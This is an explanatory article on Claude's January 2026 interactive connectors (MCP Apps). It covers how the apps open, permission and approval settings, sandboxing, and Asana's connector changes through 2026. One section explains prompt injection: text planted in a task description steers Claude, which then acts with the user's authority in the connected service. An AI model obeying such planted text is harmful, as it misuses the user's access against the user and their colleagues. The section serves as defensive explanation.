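# What the launch apps in Claude's January 2026 interactive apps release let users do

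## What Anthropic released on 26 January 2026

Claude, an AI assistant made by the American company Anthropic, answers users' typed requests in a chat window. On 26 January 2026 Anthropic released a feature that opens other companies' workplace software inside that window as a working interface, so the user can adjust a chart or edit a draft message without switching tabs. The nine launch apps, available on the first day, were Amplitude, Asana, Box, Canva, Clay, Figma, Hex, monday.com and Slack. Anthropic listed one more, from the business software company Salesforce, as "coming soon".

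### What changed for a user

Claude could already reach outside services through connectors, links that let it read data or take actions with the user's own permissions, but the results came back as text. Techzine's *Claude becomes a unified interface for workplace apps* described the older arrangement as a single request that ran in the background and returned a result. ITdaily's *Anthropic integrates apps like Slack, Figma, and Canva into Claude* noted that people had been able to connect apps since 2025 but still had to leave the chat.

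Text is poorly suited to some of this work. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project, which maintains the technical standard that connectors use, gave the example of a database query that returns hundreds of rows. An AI model can summarise the rows, but the user may want to see only last week's, sort them by revenue and then look into row 47. In a text conversation each of those steps takes another prompt, whereas an interface lets the user click instead. The model has access to what the user does in the interface, so the next typed question can start from that point.

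The release did not widen Claude's access. According to Anthropic's current help page, *Use interactive connectors in Claude*, the interface uses the permissions the user granted when connecting the service. The owner of a Team or Enterprise account can switch the interface off and leave the connector working in text. At least some of the underlying connections also predated the launch. Salesforce, which owns Slack, presented Slack's new app as an expansion of something it had announced in October.

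### The standard underneath

Connectors run on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside software and data. Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024 and transferred it in December 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. Each connector links Claude to an MCP server, a program that the connected service usually runs itself. The server offers Claude a set of tools, each of which is one named operation, such as searching tasks or sending a message.

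The main argument for a shared standard is that it reduces the number of links to build. Connecting each of five AI products to each of nine services would take 45 custom links. Anthropic calls this the "M×N integration problem", according to Techzine. If all fourteen parties follow one standard, each builds its own side once.

MCP Apps is an extension to MCP that lets a server send an interface as well as text. It became the first official MCP extension on the day Claude's interactive apps launched. The service builds the interface, and Claude displays it in the chat. Each connector's developer chooses which views and actions to support, so the launch apps can differ greatly from one another. Since March 2026, Claude has also been able to draw its own charts and diagrams, which it uses when no connected service has a suitable interface.

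### The nine launch apps

The announcement, Anthropic's *Your favorite work tools are now interactive connectors inside Claude* (2026), gave each app one line. Stripped of the marketing language, the promises were these:

| Launch app | Kind of service | Promised use inside Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Amplitude | Analytics | Build charts, then change their settings and explore trends |
| Asana | Project management | Turn a chat into projects, tasks and timelines that a team can see in Asana |
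| Box | File storage | Search for files, preview them in the chat and ask questions about their content |
| Canva | Design | Outline a presentation, then adjust its branding and design |
| Clay | Sales research | Look up companies and contact details, then draft a personal message to a contact |
| Figma | Design | Turn text and images into flowcharts, Gantt charts (bar charts of a schedule) and other diagrams |
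| Hex | Data analysis | Ask questions about data and get answers with interactive charts, tables and citations |
| monday.com | Project management | Run projects, update boards, assign tasks and view progress |
| Slack | Workplace messaging | Search past conversations, draft and format a message, and review it before posting |

These lines differ considerably in how much they offer users. Asana's describes creating a project that colleagues can open in Asana, and Slack's describes posting a message, so both apps have to change something in the service itself. Box's covers finding and reading files but doesn't mention changing or saving them. Clay's includes drafting a message but not how it gets sent. Figma's covers diagrams in FigJam, the company's online whiteboard, which is much less than designing an app or a website in Figma proper. Only Slack's line mentions a review before anything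 happens, although Claude's general approval settings apply to the other connectors too.

Nine apps launched, as The Decoder's *Anthropic brings Asana, Figma, Slack, and more tools directly into Claude* reported, but some reports counted ten. IBTimes UK's *Claude's MCP Apps Update Reveals Live Slack, Figma and Canva* (2026) promised a list of ten and named nine. The tenth was almost certainly Salesforce, because dak-dev's *MCP Apps* (2026), a developer's blog post, reached ten by including Salesforce among the companies that shipped an integration on the first day. Salesforce's app in Claude that day was Slack. The integration under Salesforce's own name had only been announced, and Anthropic's *Release notes* first record a product called Salesforce in Claude on 15 September 2026, in beta.

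### Plans and devices, at launch and since

MacRumors' *Claude AI Now Lets You Use Slack, Figma, and Canva*, published the next day, listed the apps as available at launch on the web and desktop versions of Claude with four paid plans: Pro and Max, which Anthropic sells to individuals, and Team and Enterprise, which it sells to organisations. Sean Strong, Anthropic's product manager for MCP Apps, confirmed in an interview quoted by IBTimes UK that connectors needed one of these plans and cost nothing extra. Techzine, The Decoder and TechInformed reported the same plans and devices. They were working from the same Anthropic post, so their agreement is good evidence of what the post offered but little evidence of how well the apps worked.

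Anthropic planned to add support for Claude Cowork later. In Cowork, the user sets a goal, Claude works through the steps across files and connected services, and the user reviews the finished work. Anthropic had opened it on 12 January as a research preview for Max subscribers with Macs, and had added Pro subscribers on 16 January. In that version, TechInformed explained, the user chose a folder on the computer, and Claude could read, edit, create and potentially delete files in it. Anthropic advised customers against using Cowork for regulated work, because audit logs did not capture what Claude did there.

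Anthropic lifted most of the launch restrictions within months. In February it opened connectors to Free plan users, which Engadget's *Anthropic beefs up Claude's free tier as OpenAI prepares to stuff ads* interpreted as a response to OpenAI's plan to put ads in ChatGPT. The interfaces reached Claude's iPhone and Android apps on 25 March. The current help page also lists Cowork as supported, but the date it was added is unclear because Anthropic's release notes have no entry for it.

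Anthropic made Cowork generally available on Mac and Windows on 9 April, ending its preview, and began bringing it to the web and phones on 7 July. Since 16 September, Anthropic has been merging Cowork into ordinary conversations, so users no longer have to pick a mode first. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork* product page, Claude tries a connector first, then a web browser if needed, and operates the user's screen only as a last resort, because connectors are faster and more precise. Techzine had made much the same argument in January, attributing the appeal of built-in apps to the overhead and error rates of an AI model that clicks around a screen.

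As of December 2026, users on any plan can open these interfaces on the web, desktop and phones, and Anthropic's plan table shows connectors on every tier from Free to Enterprise. But Cowork still needs a paid plan, and phones lack some of the newer views, such as a side panel that keeps an app open next to the chat, which Anthropic is still rolling out on the web and desktop.

### The edited announcement and the change of name

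Anthropic's announcement is now an unreliable source for the launch terms. The page is still dated 26 January 2026 and begins with "Starting today", but it describes the feature as available on mobile, on the Free plan and in Cowork, none of which was true at launch. Anthropic has edited the page more than once. One version lists the Free, Pro, Max, Team and Enterprise plans. Another adds Ultra, which first appears in the release notes in November 2026, suggesting that Anthropic was still revising the post late in the year. Neither version mentions the changes.

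All nine app descriptions on the page match, word for word, those MacRumors copied on 27 January, so the page is still reliable for what Anthropic promised each app would do. Reports from the time are a safer guide to who could use the apps and on which devices.

Anthropic also renamed the feature. MacRumors called the apps "interactive tools", following the original post, and the announcement's URL still contains that phrase. Other reports used "interactive apps", as did Anthropic in its release note of 25 March. The current name is "interactive connector", meaning a connector that can also show a working interface in the conversation. This is probably the clearest of the three names, since "tool" already has a narrower meaning in MCP. It also makes clear that the interface can't exist without a connector.

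Users can find these connectors in the Connectors Directory, Anthropic's catalogue of services that Claude can link to, where they have an "Interactive" badge. The help page also has a list, which includes every launch app except monday.com, eight of the nine. That list only gives examples, so the omission is weak evidence that monday.com's interface has been removed.

### How it compared with Apps in ChatGPT

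OpenAI had released something very similar almost four months earlier. Its *Introducing apps in ChatGPT and the new Apps SDK* (2025), dated 6 October, announced seven services inside ChatGPT's chat window: Booking.com, Canva, Coursera, Expedia, Figma, Spotify and Zillow. Only Canva and Figma are on both companies' lists, because OpenAI started mostly with travel, music, courses and homes, while Anthropic started with office software for paying subscribers. OpenAI included free users from the first day, but nobody in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, and its business customers got a preview on 13 November. OpenAI also let in outside developers earlier, taking submissions for a public app directory from 17 December, according to its *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025). It has since moved its apps into larger packages, which its *Plugins in ChatGPT*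 describes as combinations of apps and reusable instructions, some with interactive views in the chat. The two companies cooperated more than they competed on the technology. OpenAI had built its Apps SDK, the developer kit for ChatGPT apps, on MCP, and TechInformed noted that MCP maintainers at both companies had helped write the proposal for MCP Apps. When the extension became official, Model Context Protocol announced that ChatGPT would support it "starting this week", so a service could build one interface and offer it in both assistants.

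## How an app opens and acts inside a conversation

All nine launch apps open in much the same way, because MCP Apps fixes the order of events and each service supplies the content. For example, suppose a user keeps a team's work in an online task service and types into Claude, "Show me what's overdue on the website project."

### Signing in to the service

The user first has to connect the task service to Claude by finding it in the Connectors Directory, reading what the connector can do, clicking "Connect" and signing in. Sign-in normally uses OAuth, a common method for giving one company's software limited access to an account at another. The user approves a list of permissions, and Claude gets a token, a digital key that works in place of a password. Claude never sees the password, according to Anthropic's 2025 description of an earlier version of connectors.

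The token covers only the permissions the user approved. If a connector doesn't specify which permissions it needs, Claude asks for all those the service's sign-in system publishes, which Anthropic acknowledges may be more than the connector requires, so the consent screen is worth reading. Anthropic deletes the token when the user disconnects the service.

On Team and Enterprise plans, an owner must enable the connector before anyone else in the organisation can use it. Each member then normally signs in separately, although an owner can also authorise a connector once for everybody. The user then switches the connector on from the menu beside the chat box. Claude can bring it into the conversation when it fits the request, even if the user hasn't named it.

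### How a tool points to its interface

Claude's application receives a list of tools from the task service's MCP server, with a description of each. Claude compares the request with those descriptions and chooses a tool. Here the description might look like this (the notes after the double slashes are explanations and not part of the format):

```
{
  "name": "show_overdue_tasks",      // the name Claude uses to call it
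  "title": "Show overdue tasks",     // the name people see
  "description": "List a project's overdue tasks in a sortable table",
                                     // helps Claude decide when to use it
  "inputSchema": {                   // what Claude has to fill in
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "project": { "type": "string" } }
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true },
                                     // it changes nothing in the service
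  "_meta": {
    "ui": { "resourceUri": "ui://tasks/overdue" }
                                     // where to find the interface
  }
}
```

The last field turns an ordinary tool into an app. `_meta` holds extra information about the tool, and `resourceUri` gives the address of the web page that serves as its interface. The address starts with `ui://` because Claude's application gets the page from the MCP server, not the open web. Model Context Protocol published a very similar sample on launch day for a tool that draws charts.

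A tool has to declare its interface page before anyone uses it. According to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Overview*, this lets the application load the page early and inspect it. It also keeps the page separate from the data. In the example, the page is an empty table, and the overdue tasks arrive later.

MCP Community's *MCP Apps in Practice* (2026), a technical article for developers, lists two common mistakes in linking a tool to its page: an address that leads nowhere, and a page the server has labelled as the wrong type. In both cases the tool still works, but the answer comes back as text with no error message. To the user, this looks just like Claude deciding that a text answer was enough.

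### Loading the app

Claude fills in the project's name and calls the tool. The call passes through Anthropic's servers to the task service, which returns the overdue tasks. Claude's application loads the interface in an iframe, a web page displayed inside another. The iframe is sandboxed, meaning the browser stops the page inside it from reading or changing the page around it. Claude may first ask permission to display the app, and Anthropic advises choosing "Always allow" only for a server the user trusts.

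Once the page has loaded, Claude's application sends it details such as the available space, the user's time zone and whether the screen is in dark mode. The application then passes on the request and the result, and the table fills with tasks.

The result can have two parts, text for Claude and structured data for the interface. This split gives the app plenty of data without filling up the limited amount of text that Claude can consider at once. As a result, a table in the app might show fifty tasks when Claude has read only a short summary of them. If the user asks about one, Claude may have to look it up.

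When a result exceeds about 150,000 characters and Claude's code execution feature is active, Claude stores the result in a file and the app gets only a pointer to that file, so its interface never fills with data. Anthropic advises developers to send large results a page at a time.

### What a click does

The effect of a click depends on how the developer built the app. Sorting the table rearranges tasks the app already has, so nothing needs to leave the frame. A refresh button has to get new data from the service, so the app sends a tool call to Claude's application, which forwards it to the MCP server and returns the result. Claude doesn't need to take part, and developers can hide such tools from it. The app can also send Claude a note about what the user selected, or post a message in the conversation for Claude to answer.

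Claude sees only the user actions that an app reports, although the Model Context Protocol's launch announcement promised that the model would see what users do. After a user sorts the table and moves to its third page, Claude may not know which tasks are on the screen, so it is safer to name the task in the next question.

It's less clear what happens when a click changes something in the service. Anthropic's design guidelines tell developers to put buttons such as "Send", "Save" and "Mark complete" inside the app, and to leave free-text requests to the chat box. However, Nuxt's *Patterns & limits*, the documentation for a toolkit for building these apps, reported that as of September 2026 Claude let apps call only read-only tools, and that calls that would change something timed out. Nuxt advised developers to have the app send Claude a message asking it to make the change. This limit may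 not apply to the launch apps, because Nuxt didn't report on them specifically and Anthropic's help page on interactive connectors doesn't mention it. If it does apply, their "Save" buttons probably send Claude a request to save.

An edit inside the frame isn't necessarily saved in the service. When an app reloads, it returns to its original page and loses anything the developer hasn't stored on the service's servers. Anthropic's *Claude.ai Documentation* includes instructions for keeping only the newest copy of an app active when Claude calls the same tool more than once, which suggests that older copies further up the conversation can otherwise keep working. A user who has asked for several versions of a draft should check which version a button belongs to.

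Since launch, Anthropic has let developers give Claude tools that change what an open app displays, such as which rows are selected. Some apps can also embed the service's own website. Neither feature is available in every organisation yet.

### Inline cards, side panels and full screen

An app can appear in three places. Anthropic's current guidelines set out what each one suits:

| Display | Where it appears | Suited to | Main limits |
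|---|---|---|---|
| Inline card | In the conversation, between messages | A status update, a short list or a draft ready to send | At most two actions and four or five pieces of data; no menus and no scrolling inside the card |
| Side panel | Beside the conversation | Documents, boards and maps that the user and Claude work on together | Web and desktop only; opens at about half the width of the chat area |
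| Full screen | Across the whole window, with the chat box still visible | Dashboards, detailed analysis and document editing | No floating panels |

Search results and similar items can appear in what Anthropic calls a carousel, a variation on the inline card in which the user scrolls sideways through a row of cards. The overdue tasks would probably start as a card showing the few most urgent, which would expand to full screen to show the rest. An app can request a larger display, but Claude's application decides whether to grant it. The Model Context Protocol standard also includes a small floating window, which Claude doesn't offer.

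Inline display was part of the launch. The side panel came later. It wasn't in Anthropic's rules for full-screen apps in July 2026, but under the current rules an app goes to the panel first, where there is one, and the user can expand it from there. Full screen was already available by July, according to the rules at the time, but its start date in Claude is less certain. Another later addition lets some users open an app from Claude's menu, without asking Claude for it, and pin it to the sidebar. Pins don't carry over from the web to the desktop application.

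### Who decides what Claude may do

A connector works with the user's own permissions, so Claude can't show a private project that the user can't open in the task service. The main exception is custom connectors, which people add by address instead of choosing from the directory. Some of these use a shared credential, which lets Claude access whatever that credential can access.

Within these limits, every tool has one of three settings. "Always allow" lets Claude use the tool without asking, "Needs approval" makes Claude ask each time, and "Blocked" prevents Claude from using it. Owners of Team and Enterprise accounts can apply these settings to single tools or to whole groups, such as all the tools that write or delete. For example, an owner could let Claude read tasks but not create them. Members can't override the owner's choice. On Enterprise plans, a member's role can also have its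 own limits, and the stricter setting applies.

Individual users have similar controls. In *Claude*, a developer's note from August 2026, Hartherz explained how to make a connector read-only by blocking its whole group of write and delete tools. Hartherz warned that "Needs approval" lets calls through when Claude runs in Auto Mode, so "Blocked" is safer for an action Claude should never take.

Anthropic requires developers to give every tool in the directory a hint that it is read-only or destructive, like the `readOnlyHint` in the example above. Claude probably sorts tools by these hints, in which case a mislabelled tool would end up in the wrong group.

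According to Anthropic, an owner can use the organisation's connector settings to switch off only the interfaces, by disabling the tool calls that display them. In the example, members could still ask what was overdue and get a written list. Individual users can also disable tools from a menu in the conversation.

Claude doesn't support purchases through an app's in-chat views, and no setting enables them. This is Anthropic's restriction, since the standard itself allows for payments. At launch, an engineer at the payments company Block included checkout flows among the things developers could now build. Anthropic's policy for its directories goes further. Without written permission, software can't be listed if it moves money or carries out financial transactions for users, or if it shows advertisements.

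### Approval prompts and confirm buttons

Users can see two similar-looking requests for confirmation that come from different companies. Before using a tool, Claude may show a prompt asking for the user's approval. Anthropic controls how this prompt works, and the settings above determine whether it appears. A confirm button is part of the app, so the service's developer decides whether to include one and what it does.

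The difference between preview and direct tools matters most when Claude creates or sends something. A preview tool, such as Asana's project preview or Slack's message composer, shows a draft for the user to edit or confirm before the service saves or sends anything. Approving a preview tool only opens the draft. A direct tool makes the change without showing an editable draft, so the user can stop it only at Claude's approval prompt, and "Always allow" removes that prompt. "Always allow" is therefore fairly safe for a preview tool, but much riskier for a direct tool that sends messages to colleagues.

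Claude may not ask again after a user presses a confirm button in an app. The MCP Apps standard lets the host application (here, Claude) ask for approval when an app starts a tool call, but doesn't require it to, so it's best to treat "Send" as final.

When an app tries to open an outside web page, Claude displays a confirmation window with the full address so that the app can't silently redirect the user, according to Anthropic's *Opening external links from MCP Apps*. Connectors in the directory can register trusted destinations that open without this confirmation. Anthropic notes that Claude can refuse to open a link while an approval request is waiting for an answer.

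### Running another company's code

Opening an app means running code that neither the user nor Anthropic wrote. The main protection is the sandbox, which keeps the app away from the rest of Claude's page and from the cookies and other data that the page stores in the browser. The app can contact only those outside sites that its developer has declared in advance. All messages between the app and Claude's application use a format that the application can log, which makes it possible to investigate an app that misbehaves. On Android, apps can't use the camera, microphone or location. On iPhones, an app can use the camera or microphone if the user agrees.

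These measures do little about data that the service receives legitimately. Claude has to tell the task service which project the user asked about, and the service handles that request on its own computers and under its own terms. Those computers may be outside the United States, even if an Enterprise customer has set Claude to run only in the United States. The service may also pass the data on to another company. The security company PromptArmor reviewed all 487 connectors in Claude's directory and found that 189 (39%) appeared to call a second AI service to fulfil a request. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* attributes this to companies offering their own AI features as connector tools. That isn't a fault in itself, but a user who has agreed to share data with Anthropic and the task service may not expect another AI company to process it.

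Anthropic's checklist for connector developers forbids them from collecting more of a conversation than a tool needs and from querying Claude's memory or chat history. But outsiders can't easily see what happens on a company's servers, so these rules are harder to enforce than the browser's restrictions.

### Tools that change after review

The directory labels its connectors by how closely Anthropic has examined them. Anthropic has tested a Verified connector's tools for quality and compatibility. A Community connector has only passed a screening, and Claude shows a reminder of this before the user connects it. Anthropic warns that even the Verified label is not a security audit.

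A review also covers only the tools that existed at the time. In May 2026 Anthropic told developers that they could add, change or remove tools without resubmitting the connector, and that it had no schedule for reviewing connectors again. Claude picks up the new tools the next time it connects. This lets a service fix faults and release features quickly, but a tool that a user set to "Always allow" in the spring may do something different by the autumn. Anthropic advises users to watch for unexpected changes and connect only to developers they trust, which is reasonable but leaves much of the checking to users.

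### Hostile instructions in retrieved text

The hardest risk to remove is prompt injection, in which content that Claude reads contains text disguised as an instruction. In the task service, anyone who can write a task description can include such text. The sandbox offers little protection because the text reaches Claude in an ordinary tool result and may never involve the app's code.

Inherited permissions limit, but don't prevent, the damage an outsider can do by steering Claude. Claude can't reach anything that the user can't, but it acts with the user's full authority in the service, and an outsider who steers it can use that authority. Security researchers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate access misuses it on behalf of someone who has none.

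Research from 2026 suggests that the companies running MCP servers can't solve this alone. *Where Does MCP Security End?* (2026) applied a security framework to a business file-transfer server and found that careful design reduced the risk but could not eliminate it. The paper traces the remaining risk to MCP itself, which carries instructions and data in a single stream of natural language. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) argues that security checks have to follow data in both directions, because a tool's input can trigger powerful actions and its output can affect the model's next decision. Both papers study MCP servers in general and didn't test Claude's launch apps, so they show that the problem is real but not how often attacks would succeed against Claude.

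*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) ranks the parts of an MCP system by how much trust each deserves. The application the user talks to comes first because it enforces the rules and handles the user's consent. Servers deserve conditional trust, and the outside services and data behind them deserve none. On this view, much of the responsibility falls on Claude's application. Anthropic says Claude has built-in protections against prompt injection, and its reviewers check connectors for patterns associated with such attacks, but the company still tells users to stay alert. The most dependable precaution is to require approval for tools that write or send, and to read what Claude is about to do before approving it.

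The danger grows with the number of services in a conversation, because text from one could influence what Claude does in another. Slack asks people who use its MCP server to think carefully before using other servers alongside it, since servers differ in security and stability. Slack also lets workspace administrators approve or refuse applications that connect, and it records MCP activity in its audit logs. Part of the feature's appeal is combining services, for example to turn a Slack discussion into Asana tasks, so Slack's advice is awkward to follow. A sensible compromise is to use Claude's menu to switch on only the connectors a conversation needs.

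## Asana: turning a conversation into a project plan

Asana is an online service that teams use to record who is doing what, and by when. Its basic unit is the task, which can have an owner, dates and subtasks. Tasks belong to projects, sections divide a project into groups or stages, and a portfolio gathers several projects so a manager can follow them together. The launch app lets Claude read all of these and create most of them. For a time in early 2026, it also removed something heavy users relied on, and their complaints are the most detailed record of how the app behaves in daily use.

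### The product launch example

Asana's launch post includes many prompts for users to copy. In one, the user asks Claude to create a product launch campaign in Asana with four sections: Positioning, Content Creation, Channel Activation and Performance Tracking. The prompt doesn't list any tasks, so Claude has to come up with them, using whatever the conversation already contains. A user who has already discussed the launch with Claude in detail, or uploaded planning documents as Asana did in its demonstration, will probably get a more specific plan than one who starts with only the prompt.

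Claude then calls `create_project_preview`, which drafts a plan with sections and tasks and can include subtasks and formatted descriptions, according to Asana's *MCP Tools Reference*, the list of tools on Asana's MCP server as of early November 2026. Under Positioning, for example, the draft might have one task to interview five customers and another to write a one-page message for the sales team. At first, the plan exists only in the chat. The user reads it, asks for changes and presses "Create project", and the project appears in Asana with its sections and tasks. The user can still edit tasks in the preview after that, without leaving Claude.

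The result may be closer to an outline than a schedule. Asana's prompt has no launch date or owners, and the reference's entry for the preview doesn't mention dates or dependencies (links that make one task wait for another). A better request would include the launch date, the people involved and the team that should own the project. Naming the team matters most with the direct tool, `create_project`, because Asana's server picks a default team if Claude doesn't supply one.

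Companies that launch products regularly may do better with `create_project_from_template`, which starts a project from one of their existing Asana templates. It accepts dates and role assignments, so Claude has less to invent. It has no preview, and Asana builds the project in the background, so the user may have to wait before opening it.

### Single tasks, searches and status reports

Users can add a single task the same way. In Tom's Guide's *I used Claude for work and it completely changed my workflow*, the journalist Christoph Schwaiger connected Asana, accepted the permissions and checked Claude's settings to make sure Asana's interactive tools weren't blocked. He then asked Claude to add a task called "San Diego guest lecture" to a tracker for a series of AI lectures. Claude displayed the proposed task, and Schwaiger pressed "create task".

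The headline overstates the example, which is a single task with no date or owner that would have taken about as long to type into Asana. The walkthrough also stops at the click, without showing whether the task reached the tracker. This matters because a user in the forum thread *create_task missing from Claude connector (MCP) as of today* complained that the preview could not put a new task in a chosen project. Asana has since added the option, and its November reference lists project and section selection, along with subtasks, among the task preview's features.

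Claude can also show search results in an interface. `search_tasks_preview` displays a list of tasks filtered by text, person, project, start or due date range, or completion status. This suits a user who wants to browse, but it works badly when Claude needs to act on the list. In *Why again official Asana integration pushes some dam "interactive widgets"??*, Brandt reports that the tasks appeared on the screen but their content did not reach Claude. Brandt had been talking to Claude on the move, when a list to tap through is least useful. Asana's support staff acknowledged the problem and suggested asking Claude for "raw text only".

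A user can ask Claude what is behind schedule in the marketing campaigns, or what is blocking a rebrand. Claude's `get_status_overview` tool finds the matching projects or portfolios and returns their latest status updates, task summaries and flagged blockers, and Claude writes the answer as text. The answer depends on how well the team keeps its records, so a blocker that nobody has flagged may well be missing. Claude can also post a status update to a project or portfolio, with a title, some text and a colour such as green for on track.

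Claude can't add a project to an Asana portfolio. Matthias_Kl requested this feature in the forum thread *Let Claude create portfolios and add projects to them in Asana*, on behalf of a team that already used Claude for tasks, projects and status updates. Asana's staff confirmed in another thread, *Feature Request*, that the feature was missing, and gave no date for adding it. A manager who tracks launches in a portfolio therefore still has to open Asana and add the project by hand after creating the product launch campaign in Claude.

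Asana's most ambitious launch promise was that Claude could assign tasks. In one prompt, the user asks Claude to assign all the design tasks in a project to the Design team "based on their usual responsibilities". The tools let Claude list a team's members, read who owns existing tasks and set owners on up to 50 tasks at once. None of them returns a person's usual responsibilities, so Claude has to infer these from names and past tasks. That may work well if the same person always makes the banners, but it won't show that the person is on leave next week unless someone has recorded the leave in Asana.

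### Whether Claude builds a timeline

Anthropic opened its launch announcement by saying that users could "Build and update project timelines in Asana". The word "timelines" is ambiguous because Asana has a feature called Timeline, a tab in each project that lays the tasks out along a calendar. Asana includes it only in paid plans, from Starter upwards.

None of the three interactive tools in the November reference draws that calendar. The reference describes in-chat drafts made of sections, tasks and subtasks, and in-chat task lists that users can filter by date. Claude can also read a task's dates and report them in text. Asana's launch post offered a separate prompt for the calendar, which asks Claude to show the project in Asana "so I can see the full timeline", so the launch app probably didn't draw timelines in the chat.

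The promise is more accurate if it means that Claude supplies the tasks and dates and Asana displays them on a timeline. A task appears on the timeline automatically once it has a due date or date range. Tasks without dates go into an "Unscheduled" list at the side, so if Claude drafts the product launch campaign without dates, the Timeline tab will show an empty calendar next to a long list. Subtasks don't inherit their parent task's project, so someone has to add each one to the project and give it a date before it appears on the project's timeline.

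Rescheduling is where Asana's own view still has an advantage. The user can select several tasks and drag them to new dates together, or draw a dependency by dragging a connector from one task to another. Asana's *How to manage tasks with timeline view* uses the example of a party, in which choosing the venue blocks the catering and the catering blocks the invitations. Depending on the project's settings, moving the venue task can shift the tasks behind it and skip weekends, or it can leave them where they are, so that the invitations go out before anyone has booked a venue. In Claude, the user would ask for the change in words, such as "move everything in Content Creation back a week". The tools reference doesn't cover whether Asana then shifts the dependent tasks as well, so it is safer to ask Claude to move those too and to check the result in the Timeline tab. (Claude can also produce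 a Gantt chart through Figma, but that is a drawing.)

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic released the upgrade described in its *Working with Claude Sheets, Whiteboards, and Interactive Connectors* (2026). According to KIberblick's *Claude arbeitet jetzt direkt in Asana und Canva* (2026), a German article published two days later, an Asana board can now open in Claude's side panel or full screen, and the user can watch Claude's changes appear in it. A board arranges tasks in columns, without a calendar. KIberblick named Confluence and Notion, two services for writing shared documents, as opening with their full editor, but did not include Asana. The new view may offer the Timeline tab, but for now it is safer to assume that a user who needs the calendar has to open Asana.

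### Trouble with start dates and dependencies

A timeline also needs the right dates, and in early 2026 Claude sometimes could not set them. By about 22 March, a user had reported in Asana's forum that changes to a task's start date appeared to succeed but were not saved, although due dates worked. Without a start date, the timeline can't show that a task takes two weeks. Asana's replies in the thread don't mention a fix, but the November reference lists dates among the things Claude can change, without separating start dates from due dates, so the fault is probably gone. Changing the start date of one task would show whether it works before you reschedule a whole project.

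The connector also had a separate problem with custom date fields, which companies add to their tasks. In *Claude connector not able to update date fields*, Cosby describes using Claude for daily updates until around April, when the connector stopped accepting these dates. Asana requires them in a structured format, but the connector could send only plain text or numbers. An Asana employee suggested reporting the problem to the connector's maintainers, and Cosby replied that the maintainer appeared to be Asana. The employee also escalated the problem within the company, but the thread ends without a fix.

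In early April 2026, users complained that the new version of the connector had no tools for task dependencies. Asana restored support on 13 April by letting `update_tasks` add and remove dependencies, and the November reference still lists this feature.

### How users lost and regained direct task creation

Before the launch, Claude would create an Asana task when a user asked for one, but afterward it opened a preview and waited for the user. In a reply to Asana's forum announcement, one user praised the new interface but said that previously they could give Claude some information, walk away and come back to find the work done in Asana. The user asked whether they could get the old connector back.

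Around 11 February 2026, Asana released the second version of its MCP server, V2, and said it would shut down V1 on 11 May. Asana's *[New] V2 MCP server now generally available!* explained that V2 had less than half as many tools because a long list takes up room in the text an AI model can consider at once and makes it harder for the model to choose among them. V2 could create tasks directly. A user of Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, posted a list of 15 tools that included `create_task` and `create_project`. But in Claude and ChatGPT, which could display interfaces, Asana offered only the previews, not direct creation.

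While updating V2, Asana then accidentally removed task creation from V1 too, breaking routines that had worked the day before. *create_task missing from Claude connector (MCP) as of today* contains reports from users, several of whom had built company workflows on the tool. Asana apologised and restored it in V1. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, shares its Asana connection with Claude, so it kept trying to open previews, which its text-only version cannot display, and could not create tasks or projects at all.

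Some users still hoped that the missing tool in V2 was also a bug. In the same thread, Asana confirmed that preview-only creation was the expected behaviour in Claude and ChatGPT. It suggested V1 as a stopgap, but V1 was due to close in May.

The most detailed objection came in early April from Michael Kenning, who directs system administration at a grocery chain with more than 20 shops. Kenning's team of 15 planned its work in Asana through Claude, and one session could create 15 to 20 tasks, with owners, custom fields and dependencies, in under two minutes. With V2, Kenning counted 11 clicks for a parent task with 10 subtasks. Kenning also rejected the argument for a shorter list of tools, saying that a user who tells Claude which tool to use doesn't need Claude to guess. Another user had asked an AI agent to build a project with 15 tasks and about 96 subtasks from a document that people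 had already approved, and had to click for every subtask (*Remove forced preview confirmation for bulk subtask add via AI agent*).

Asana relented on 13 April, when John Baldo, who had announced V2 for the company, wrote that Claude could again create tasks without a preview. The new `create_tasks` tool could also make subtasks and handle several tasks in one call. Asana instructed Claude in the tool descriptions to use this tool for several tasks at once or when the user asked to skip confirmation. Users could also switch off the task preview. Creating a project still required a preview in both Claude and ChatGPT, and ChatGPT users still needed one for tasks.

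By November that restriction had gone from Asana's documentation, which lists `create_project` as creating a project immediately. The choices now look like this:

| Job | With an interface in the chat | Without a preview |
|---|---|---|
| Create a project | `create_project_preview` drafts sections and tasks for review | `create_project` creates the project at once, with sections and tasks if requested |
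| Create tasks | `create_task_preview` drafts one task, with subtasks if requested | `create_tasks` creates up to 50 tasks per call |
| Find tasks | `search_tasks_preview` displays a list | `search_tasks` or `get_tasks` returns data to Claude |
| Change tasks | None | `update_tasks` changes up to 50 tasks per call |
| Delete a task | None | `delete_task` also removes its subtasks, except those that belong to another project |

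As of late November, Anthropic's Connectors Directory entry, *Asana*, still listed the preview tools as the only way to create anything, which conflicts with other sources. The entry is almost certainly out of date, because it advertises more than 30 tools but lists only 15, some under names that Asana has since changed. However, Asana warns that tools can vary between AI assistants and as it rolls out changes. Users can check which Asana tools Claude has in the connector's settings or by asking Claude.

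Asana also seems to have rebuilt its tool list to about its old size, though with different tools, within nine months of cutting it by more than half. Its reference now lists 44 tools, almost three times as many as the Codex user found. In March, a forum user who wanted more functions counted 42 on the official server, most likely V1.

### Is one click per task worth it?

Asana argues that previews keep people responsible for the work. Arnab Bose, the company's chief product officer, told VentureBeat on launch day that "Users review and approve before tasks are created and projects are built." In the same interview, published as *Asana launches Claude integration, says AI models are 'context-starved' without enterprise data*, Bose attributes most AI errors to a lack of context, because a model can write well but lack information about a company's goals or approval rules.

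A new project is worth reviewing before approval because Claude has made up most of the plan. One wrong assumption can affect thirty tasks, and one click approves them all. Without the preview, colleagues might start work on a plan the user has never read. The preview also gives the user a chance to spot a strange task that came from hostile text in an uploaded document.

It is a poor argument for 96 clicks, because the user in that case had already reviewed the content in a form much easier to read than a series of small cards. Few people are still checking anything by the fortieth identical button, and when an agent works overnight, nobody is there to press it. The previews of early 2026 also lacked functions that the direct tools had, including subtasks, so even users who accepted the principle couldn't build the projects they wanted.

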